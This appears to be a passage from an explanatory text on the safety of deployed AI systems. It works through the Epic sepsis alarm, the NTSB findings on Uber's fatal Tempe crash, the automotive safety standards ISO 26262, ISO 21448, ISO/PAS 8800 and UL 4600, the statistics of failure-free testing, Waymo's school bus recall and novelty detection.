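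These shifts often occur together. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the original program did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. A drop in AUC doesn't show which of these differences caused it.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

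Let *s* be the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the prevalence, which is the share of stays with sepsis. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are true is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

In the Michigan study, *s* was 0.33, *c* was 0.83 and *p* was 0.066. The table shows the results for 10,000 stays, first with these figures and then with half the prevalence and the same program.

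| | Prevalence 6.6% | Prevalence 3.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 660 | 330 |
| True alarms | 218 | 109 |
| False alarms | 1,588 | 1,644 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 12.1% | 6.2% |

At the lower prevalence, staff would check almost as many alarms but find only half as many sepsis cases. About one alarm in 16 would be true instead of one in eight, even though the program is just as good at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which may not hold if the patients also differ in other ways. The second hospital could raise its threshold to get a higher share of true alarms, but it would miss more cases.

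### Alert fatigue and the response of staff

The program can calculate every score correctly and still not help patients, because it relies on staff to treat them. After a dozen false alarms, a nurse may take longer to check the next patient or may dismiss the alert, a problem known as alert fatigue. Staff can also trust the program too much and give antibiotics to patients who don't need them. Both problems belong to external safety because they depend on how people use the program, and a test that only compares scores with diagnoses can't detect them.

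One remedy is to mute further alerts about a patient for a while after the first. The four-system study recommends this, and in its simulations an eight-hour mute substantially reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues tried an eight-hour mute on their data, the AUC for individual scores fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced the program just before some patients developed sepsis. A hospital could let a sharp rise in the score override the mute, but this would bring back some of the alerts.

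The most direct measure of external safety is whether fewer patients die. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that sepsis alert systems in general were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. But Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested a benefit from Epic's program. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower after the hospital introduced the alerts. However, staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if nobody receives better treatment.

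### What a test at each hospital can establish

Hospitals have had to do much of this checking themselves. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not have to review Epic's program before hospitals used it, and that no formal system tracked its performance across hospitals. Without that review, later versions also have no FDA-approved change plan.

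A hospital can learn from a local test how many alerts to expect, how many of them will be true and which threshold to use. It can't simply copy another hospital's threshold. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases.

Some groups of patients have too few sepsis cases to test the alarm. Mass General Brigham had 1,397 obstetric admissions, with one case of sepsis under the CDC definition and one under Sepsis-3. The AUC for this group was 0.04 under the CDC definition and 0.80 under Sepsis-3, but neither is reliable because each depends on a single sepsis case.

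The test's definition of sepsis also depends on what staff do. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that nobody recognized or treated does not count as a miss. Once the alarm is in use, its alerts may lead staff to order both, so that the patient counts as a case and the alarm looks more accurate than it is. A silent test, in which staff don't see the scores, avoids this effect but doesn't show how they would respond to alerts. To find out whether the alarm helps, a hospital could show alerts for a randomly chosen half of its patients and compare the outcomes, though this would take many more patients than a test of accuracy.

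A good result also doesn't guarantee good performance later. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline over almost six months, but in 2020 the number of alerts rose sharply within weeks. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) therefore recommends that hospitals keep monitoring and updating their AI systems and check for changes such as new measuring devices. After nurses at Michigan reported too many alerts in April 2020, the hospital turned the alerts off and relied on the staff's own judgment. This was within a month of its first COVID-19 admission.

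## The Tempe crash and the safety standards for automated vehicles

An automated vehicle acts on its own predictions, often within a second or two, whereas a sepsis alarm only advises staff. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No part of the vehicle had broken. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data and camera footage and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

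### The last six seconds

Uber had added its own driving system to the vehicle, a Volvo XC90. The system had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route.

When the sensors detected an object, the system classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It assigned a goal to objects in most classes, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. It then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. But whenever the class changed, the system discarded the history and treated the object as new. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary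 and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 meters) away. The system then classified her as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
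| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Along the left lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the system changed the object's class, it had only one position to work from. One position does not show which way something is moving, so the system usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When the class stayed the same long enough to build up a history of positions, the system predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Neither prediction allowed for someone walking across the road. The system planned to steer around what it classed as a stationary object 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

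The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, that might not have been enough, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. To predict that such a person would cross, it had to rely on their measured speed and direction, and it had to classify them as a pedestrian continuously.

### One second without braking

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this second, but no sound warned her.

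If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the system braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the collision less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was traveling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel.

The NTSB reports that Uber introduced the delay because it was worried about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for no reason is also dangerous, since the driver behind may not stop in time. Between September 2016 and the crash, other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times while the cars were driving themselves, counting collisions from all causes.

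The limits on braking were also part of the problem. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 meters from the woman when the delay began. Braking from 43 mph at 7 m/s², it needed about 27 meters to stop. The jerk limit would also have made braking build up so slowly that, even without the delay, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. The brakes could reach 0.92 g on that road, which shortens the stopping distance to about 21 meters, not counting the time they take to reach full force.

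### The operator and the company

The operator looked down at the center console six seconds before impact and kept looking there for five seconds. Her phone was in the console, and according to the streaming service's records, her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. They named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

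They also listed contributing causes at Uber: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Complacency gets worse as the machine improves, because the person sees fewer failures. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. When they checked between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the ban on using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. It had no safety department, and the head of operations acted as safety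 manager without experience in safety management.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, which were off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. The emergency brakes prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organization, got similar results in a physical test, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down significantly.

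The NTSB listed two further contributing causes. The woman crossed outside a crosswalk with enough methamphetamine in her blood to indicate impairment, and Arizona's transportation department did not supervise automated vehicle tests closely enough.

### What broke and what worked as designed

Investigators found no defect in the brakes, lights or tires, and the driving system recorded no sensor or system failure. Decisions by Uber's engineers led to the loss of tracking history, the missing goal for pedestrians, the one-second delay and the Volvo's inactive automatic emergency braking.

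The changing classes are harder to categorize. Nobody intended the system to classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, so its output was wrong, but a classifier can be wrong about some inputs even when every part is intact. The unstable classification was a weakness in robustness, and therefore in internal safety, and the rule about tracking history made it much more dangerous. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its class changed, which made unstable classifications less harmful.

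The car industry has separate standards for these two kinds of cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers designs that are insufficient even when nothing has broken.

### ISO 26262 and malfunctions

ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A manufacturer lists the dangerous events that a malfunction could cause and rates each one for severity from 0 to 3, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event could hurt someone) from 0 to 4, and controllability from 0 to 3, where 3 means the driver can hardly prevent the harm.

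If none of the ratings is zero, their sum determines the required level of care. A total of 10 corresponds to level D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 correspond to C, B and A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. For example, suppose a faulty circuit could disable a car's brakes in city traffic. The event could be fatal (3), the situation is common (4) and the driver can do little (3), so the total is 10 and level D applies. If the fault could occur only in rare conditions, with an exposure of 1, the total would be 7 and level A would apply.

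An automated vehicle usually gets a worse controllability rating than an ordinary car, because the person inside may not be watching, or there may be nobody inside. The manufacturer must then rely on the vehicle to detect its own faults. Uber's system did this to some extent, and could disengage and sound an alert immediately after a sensor error or a system fault. The lidar was working before the crash, and if it had failed as the car approached the site, the operator might have heard a warning several seconds earlier than she did.

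The 2018 second edition of ISO 26262 is still in force. A third is in preparation, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, on software, has reached the stage where national standards bodies comment on the draft. UL, a company that tests and certifies products, predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would not appear before 2027.

### ISO 21448 and its four areas

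ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers two kinds of insufficiency. A specification is insufficient if it leaves out something the vehicle needs to do, such as allowing for people who cross away from crosswalks. Performance is insufficient if a component cannot do its job well enough, as when a classifier keeps changing how it classifies the same person. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers, but includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

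An insufficiency can remain harmless for years until a triggering condition occurs, meaning a specific feature of a situation that exposes the weakness and leads to dangerous behavior. For example, if a camera has trouble distinguishing white objects from a bright sky, a white truck against low sun is a triggering condition, because the car may fail to brake for it. Someone is hurt only if the truck is also in the car's way and nobody intervenes. An engineer can reduce the risk by improving the camera, adding a radar, or keeping the car off the road when the sun is low.

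ISO divides all the scenarios that a vehicle might meet into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 so small that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer first describes what the vehicle should do and where it will drive, and works out what could go wrong. The developer then looks for insufficiencies and the conditions that would trigger them, improves the design or restricts the vehicle's use, and tests the vehicle in the known hazardous scenarios. A scenario that the vehicle now handles safely moves from area 2 to area 1.

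For area 3, the developer needs tests that can reveal unexpected situations, such as long drives on public roads or simulations with random combinations of traffic, weather and light. Each hazardous scenario they reveal moves from area 3 to area 2, where engineers can work on it. This process continues after release. *What Is ISO 21448?*, a guide by the software safety company Validas, explains that when an unknown scenario becomes known, the manufacturer has to update its cars to handle it.

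Restricting where and when a vehicle drives can reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios it faces, even if engineers learn nothing new. Uber kept its Tempe cars off highways, out of heavy rain and snow, and below 45 mph, but allowed them to drive at night. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it kept its cars on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, although ISO is reviewing it. Its predecessor, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), appeared ten months after the crash. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 were both written for vehicles in series production, not for prototypes like Uber's, but they are still useful for classifying the causes of the crash.

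### Where the crash fits

None of the main contributions from Uber and its operator was a malfunction of the kind that ISO 26262 covers.

| What contributed | Type of cause | Whether Uber knew of it |
|---|---|---|
| No goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks | Insufficient specification | Yes, operators trained for such pedestrians |
| Tracking history lost when the class changed | Insufficient specification | It knew the rule, but perhaps not this effect |
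| Class kept changing | Insufficient performance | It could expect such errors in a test system |
| One-second delay, and no hard braking to soften a collision | Insufficient specification | Yes, it chose both |
| Volvo's emergency brakes turned off | Insufficient specification | Yes, it chose this |
| Operator looking at a phone | Foreseeable misuse | Yes, it had caught 18 others |

A person crossing a wide road at night, away from a crosswalk, therefore belongs in area 2. Operators told NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber's training course used motorized dummies to prepare for them. The exact combination arguably belongs in area 3, because perhaps nobody had realized that the system would reclassify a person with a bicycle so often that it kept losing her history. Uber could have protected against this combination without foreseeing it, because emergency brakes that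 responded to anything solid in the lane would not have depended on the correct classification.

The four areas also do not specify who must know about a scenario for it to count as known. Uber's operators knew that people cross between intersections, but its software did not assign those people a goal. One department of a company can know about a scenario while the company still releases a design that does not account for it. This is one reason the investigators gave so much attention to Uber's lack of a safety department.

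Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly at 88 meters and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that the scenario had moved to area 1. It is much weaker evidence about area 3, for the same reason that a Go program's success against an old attack is weak evidence that it can withstand the next one.

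### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

A learned classifier recognizes pedestrians without a readable rule that an engineer could compare with a specification. According to UL, neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 addresses the malfunctions specific to machine learning models or how developers produce these models.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is meant to fill this gap. It covers three sources of danger in an AI component: random hardware errors, systematic errors, and outputs that are not good enough. Hardware errors resemble the faults in ISO 26262, and poor outputs resemble the insufficiencies in ISO 21448, but ISO/PAS 8800 applies both ideas to the AI component itself and to its development.

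The developer starts with a safety requirement for the whole vehicle and translates it into requirements for the model and its data. If the vehicle must not hit people who cross the road at night, for example, the model might have to detect 99.9% of pedestrians within 80 meters in the dark and keep each one's class the same over time. The training and test data would need enough people in dark clothes, people with bicycles and strollers, and people crossing between intersections. Since the model will still make mistakes, the developer also has to design the rest of the system to limit their effects, for example by keeping an object's history when its class changes. The developer then uses the test results as evidence in an argument that the vehicle is safe.

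These numbers are invented, and choosing realistic ones is the hard part. A model might meet the 99.9% target on average and still miss most people with strollers if they are rare in the test data. ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties that can support a claim of safety and explains general principles of machine learning, but it does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. By February 2026, ISO had marked it for revision.

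ISO and IEC also have a technical report on AI in safety functions, TR 5469, which is not specific to cars. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A safety function is one that prevents harm, such as stopping a robot when someone enters its cage. The report classifies AI technology by how far existing safety standards can apply to it, and its uses by how much they affect safety. A simple model whose workings engineers understand may fit the existing standards even inside a safety function, while a deep network in the same role needs additional evidence or may be unsuitable. For technology that does not fit, the report divides the work into three stages (gathering data, building a model from it and producing outputs) and has the developer set acceptance criteria for each. It also warns that a model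 that keeps improving in use moves away from the behavior engineers tested. The ISO/IEC 22440 series is intended to develop the report into requirements, guidance and worked examples.

### The safety argument in UL 4600

To decide whether a vehicle is safe enough, engineers often combine this evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision.

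The argument starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. For example, the claim that a car will not hit pedestrians may depend on the claim that it detects them in time, which depends on test results at various distances and light levels. UL 4600 lists many subjects that the argument must cover, though the developer may exclude some of them by explaining why they do not apply. The standard does not prescribe particular sensors or set a maximum crash rate. People independent of the developers then assess the argument. The developer must also choose measurements that would show after release if a claim was wrong.

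This method would have required Uber to defend its assumption that the operator of a Tempe car would take over in an emergency. The evidence for that assumption was poor because Uber gave the operator no warning when the one-second delay began, had recently removed the second person from the cars, and had caught 18 operators with phones. An independent assessor could have rejected Uber's argument without knowing anything about classifiers.

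But a safety case depends on the judgment of the people who write and assess it. Developers who want to release a product may look for evidence that supports doing so, and an assessor can overlook the same hazard they did. The lists in UL 4600 make this less likely for hazards that someone has already thought of. The first edition of the standard was published in 2020 and the third in 2023. The NTSB, which saw a draft in 2019, noted that it focused on production vehicles and was not expected to give comprehensive guidance on testing prototypes.

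The US government did not require anyone to submit such an argument at that time either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, asked companies for voluntary safety reports and did not evaluate them. Sixteen companies had submitted a report, while 62 had permits to test automated vehicles in California alone. NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the reports from companies that test on public roads and check whether those companies' safeguards are adequate.

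### How many miles without a death would be enough

A company might hope to avoid these arguments by driving until the record speaks for itself. Suppose a vehicle has a constant chance *r* of a fatal failure on each mile, and that the miles are independent. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*rn*).

To support the claim that the true rate is below *r* with 95% confidence, the company needs a record so good that a vehicle with rate *r* would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

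e^(−*rn*) ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*.

The Bayesian calculation that Bloomfield and Rushby used for aircraft gives the same answer. The probability that the rate is below *r* after *n* failure-free miles is 1 − e^(−*rn*), which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*r*.

In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB put the number of road deaths in the United States in 2018 at 36,560. Americans drove about 3.24 trillion miles that year, so the rate was about 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula then gives

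*n* ≈ 3 / (1.13 × 10^−8) ≈ 265 million miles.

Uber's 40 test cars in Tempe would have needed about 30 years to cover the required distance, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. One death along the way would have raised that distance to about 420 million miles.

By March 2018, Uber's cars had traveled the route of the crash about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if every trip covered the full 11.2 miles. Without a death, that distance supports only the claim that the fatality rate is below about one per 187,000 miles, a limit around 475 times the human rate.

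Even a vehicle that is safer than human drivers could fail this test. One with half the human fatality rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 265 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance. The company could instead measure a more common event. If human drivers have some type of minor collision once every 500,000 miles, 1.5 million miles without one are enough to support the claim that the vehicle has fewer. But the company would then need a reason to think that fewer minor collisions also mean fewer deaths, because the two can have different causes.

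The human average may not be the right standard either. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that the level of risk a society tolerates depends on the context and that setting it requires dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so an automated vehicle could beat it and still be more dangerous than a sober person driving a new car.

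### Why the miles must come from the same software and similar roads

The formula uses a single rate *r* for all *n* miles, so if the company updates the software halfway through, strictly speaking only the later miles count toward the new version. An update that fixes a known problem will probably make the vehicle safer, but the formula cannot show this.

The company could argue that an update affected only a small part of the software, so most of the old evidence still applies. This may be reasonable for a change to the screen inside the car. It is less convincing for a retrained neural network, because new training examples can alter the model's behavior on inputs that seem unrelated to them.

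The test roads also have to resemble the roads where people will use the vehicle. Suppose one mile in ten in ordinary use will be on wide city roads at night, but only one test mile in a hundred is. Then a test of 265 million miles includes 2.65 million such miles instead of 26.5 million, and provides a tenth as much evidence about the most dangerous conditions as a representative test would. Testers can correct for this by analyzing each type of road separately, but only if they know which differences matter.

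Miles driven on the same route are also not independent, because each lap has mostly the same buildings, lanes and signs. A car could complete thousands of laps safely and still fail at an unfamiliar intersection a mile away.

### Whether anyone can measure the unknown

A developer is supposed to make area 3 small, but nobody can list the scenarios in it, since listing one would make it known. There is also no complete list of what can happen on a road, so nobody can say that a vehicle handles 99% of it. A team that has found 1,000 hazardous scenarios may have found nearly all of them or only a tiny fraction.

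Part of the answer is that ISO 21448 does not require a count of the unknown hazardous scenarios. Its separate clause on evaluating them is concerned with their combined risk, which can be estimated without knowing what they are. If a vehicle drives *n* representative miles and meets no new hazardous scenario, the formula above supports the claim that it will meet them at a rate below about three per *n* miles.

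When new scenarios keep turning up, a team can estimate how often more will appear from the number seen exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method for codebreaking during the Second World War. Suppose test cars drive a million miles and record 300 kinds of surprise, 40 of them only once. New kinds will then continue to appear at a rate of about 40 per million miles. If the number of kinds seen only once falls as testing continues, the team has some evidence that area 3 is getting smaller.

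Both estimates assume that the test miles are representative, and neither can rule out very rare events. A scenario that occurs once in 50 million miles will probably not appear in a test of a million miles. If every car in the United States used the same system, the scenario would occur about 65,000 times a year. The estimates also require someone to notice each surprise. A system that loses a pedestrian's tracking history causes no visible problem if the pedestrian stays on the sidewalk, and a distracted operator will not report the failure.

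The standards therefore do not rely on estimates alone. A developer can limit where the vehicle drives, add protection that works without recognizing the situation, provide a fallback for situations the vehicle detects as new, and keep collecting data after release. Together these measures are a reasonable response to the objection, although they cannot prove that area 3 is small.

A manufacturer that discovers a hazardous scenario has to update its vehicles, but each update weakens the evidence from miles driven with earlier software. The manufacturer can repeat its tests of known scenarios in simulation within days and release the update to a few vehicles first, but it can't quickly repeat the millions of miles that might reveal an unknown scenario. Uber's revised software handled the Tempe scenario in simulation, but the 50,000 trips along that route had used earlier versions.

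## Waymo robotaxis at stopped school buses

A software update can also introduce a new hazard. In autumn 2025, robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. The cars had no human operator on board to correct them. A stopped American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. On an undivided road, traffic in both directions has to wait because children may cross in front of the bus.

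### How an update led to the violations

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, describes the cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

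Making way for a bus is sensible at an ordinary bus stop, and the hazard appeared only when the older feature was combined with the new predictions. No part had broken, so in the terms of ISO 21448 this was an insufficient design rather than a malfunction. Testing the prediction method alone could have shown an improvement and still missed the problem.

In the first event that Waymo traced to this cause, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta on the same day, in which a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report about the Atlanta event. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought that similar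 incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and on October 30 the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. It installed the new software on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the installation.

### The recall and the violations after it

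Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, but gave no figures. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused to suspend service.

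The district counted at least five violations after Waymo first assured it that the problem was solved, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. On December 1, after issuing its 20th citation, the district published videos of the earlier violations.

Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It kept the cars in service because it had already installed the software that the recall required. The company said the behavior had caused no collisions. But the violations continued, and by late January the district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB opened its own investigation on January 23.

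On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate. It reported that most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026 (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed, but the query could lead it to demand another recall.

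The published counts differ because they cover different things. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) gives the figure for Atlanta, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) describes the figures in NHTSA's query.

| Who counted | What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
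| Atlanta's school district | Violations from May to November 11, 2025 | 6 |
| Austin's school district | Violations from the start of the school year to November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin's school district | Violations from the start of the school year to January 2026 | 23 |
| Waymo | Citations it traced to the August software | 12 |
| NHTSA | Austin citations listed in the 2026 query | 8 |
| NHTSA | All incidents | Confidential |

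Waymo traced only 12 citations to the August software. Atlanta's count begins in May, and if a car did pass a bus that early, the August release cannot have caused it. Some of the violations probably had other causes, which the November fix may not have addressed.

The fix may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose there were 25 incidents in the nine school weeks before the fix and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it. Most incidents would then have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.8 to 0.9.

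Waymo's record since March is also evidence of improvement. In the autumn of 2025, its cars committed about 1.5 violations a week in Austin, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). At that rate, the district would have recorded about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. If the district watched as closely as before, the rate has clearly fallen. But by the rule used for failure-free miles, 20 weeks without a citation support only the claim that the rate is below about one violation every seven weeks. Police and schools also miss some violations. Waymo found the September 22 event through its own monitoring, and it did not lead to a citation.

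### The remote worker's wrong answer

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one later violation that had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

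Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the incident or explained the agent's answer.

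The November fix stopped the software from prioritizing a clear road over waiting for a bus. In this case the car did wait, but it drove on after a person gave it false information. Almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what role remote assistance played around school buses and when a car or an agent could decide to pass one. The agency defined the system under investigation to include equipment and software outside the car, so by that definition Waymo's system can fail even if everything in the car works.

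### How a fallback can fail

The fallback on East Oltorf Street had three steps, each of which can fail: the software registered uncertainty about the bus, the car stayed where it was, and a person received a question.

The software may be wrong without registering any uncertainty. In Waymo's account of the autumn violations, the cars were stopping or had stopped for the bus, then drove on because the software miscalculated who was blocking whom. Nothing in that account suggests uncertainty that would have triggered a question. KataGo also misjudged positions without registering uncertainty in the games it lost through ring-shaped groups of stones.

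Stopping is safer than moving at a stopped school bus, and the law requires it there. But other vehicles may hit a car that stops in a freeway lane, and a car that stops in a narrow street can block an ambulance.

The person may also be slow, out of reach or mistaken. How much weight a car should give to an agent's answer depends on the harm each mistake can do. Let *p* be the probability that the bus's signals are active, *C* the cost of passing the bus if they are, and *W* the much smaller cost of a needless wait. Driving on is reasonable only if

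*pC* < *W*, or *p* < *W*/*C*.

Suppose an illegal pass is 10,000 times as bad as a needless wait. The car should then drive on only if *p* is below 0.01%. Suppose also that the software puts *p* at 50% and that agents give the wrong answer 1% of the time. After an agent answers "no", Bayes' rule gives

*p* = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 1%.

This is a hundred times too high, so the car should keep waiting. A second agent who independently gave the same answer would bring *p* down to about 0.01%, roughly the limit. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake, in which case the second answer adds much less. These numbers are invented, but if wrongly passing the bus is worse than waiting unnecessarily by a similar ratio, one "no" from a fairly reliable person is not enough to outweigh real doubt about a school bus.

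### Detecting that a situation is new

A car's software can estimate its uncertainty about something familiar, such as whether a bus's lights are on. Novelty detection is meant to flag scenes unlike anything in the training data. One common method, which Waymo may or may not use, measures how much a scene differs from the training examples.

A neural network converts each camera image into a list of numbers, called features, before it produces an answer. The developer calculates the average features of the training images, *μ*, and a table Σ, the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with features *z*, the Mahalanobis distance is

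*d* = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)).

If the features vary independently, this formula combines how many standard deviations each one is from its average. For example, suppose two features have averages of 10 and 5 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. A scene with the values 16 and 9 is three standard deviations from the first average and four from the second, so *d* = √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the developer set the limit at 4, the car treats the scene as new and starts its fallback.

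The method depends on what the network has learned to represent. If its features barely distinguish a traffic light without power from other dark objects on poles, the distance will be small and the car will not treat the scene as new. A harmless but unusual object, such as a parade float, may produce a very large distance.

Even an accurate detector mostly raises false alarms when new situations are rare. Suppose 1,000 cars each assess 10,000 scenes a day, and one scene in 100,000 is new. The detector catches 99% of the new scenes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary ones. Each day it catches 99 of the 100 new scenes and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Low prevalence has the same effect on the sepsis alarm. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 100,000 ordinary scenes. This would require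 a higher alarm threshold, which would also make the detector miss more of the new scenes.

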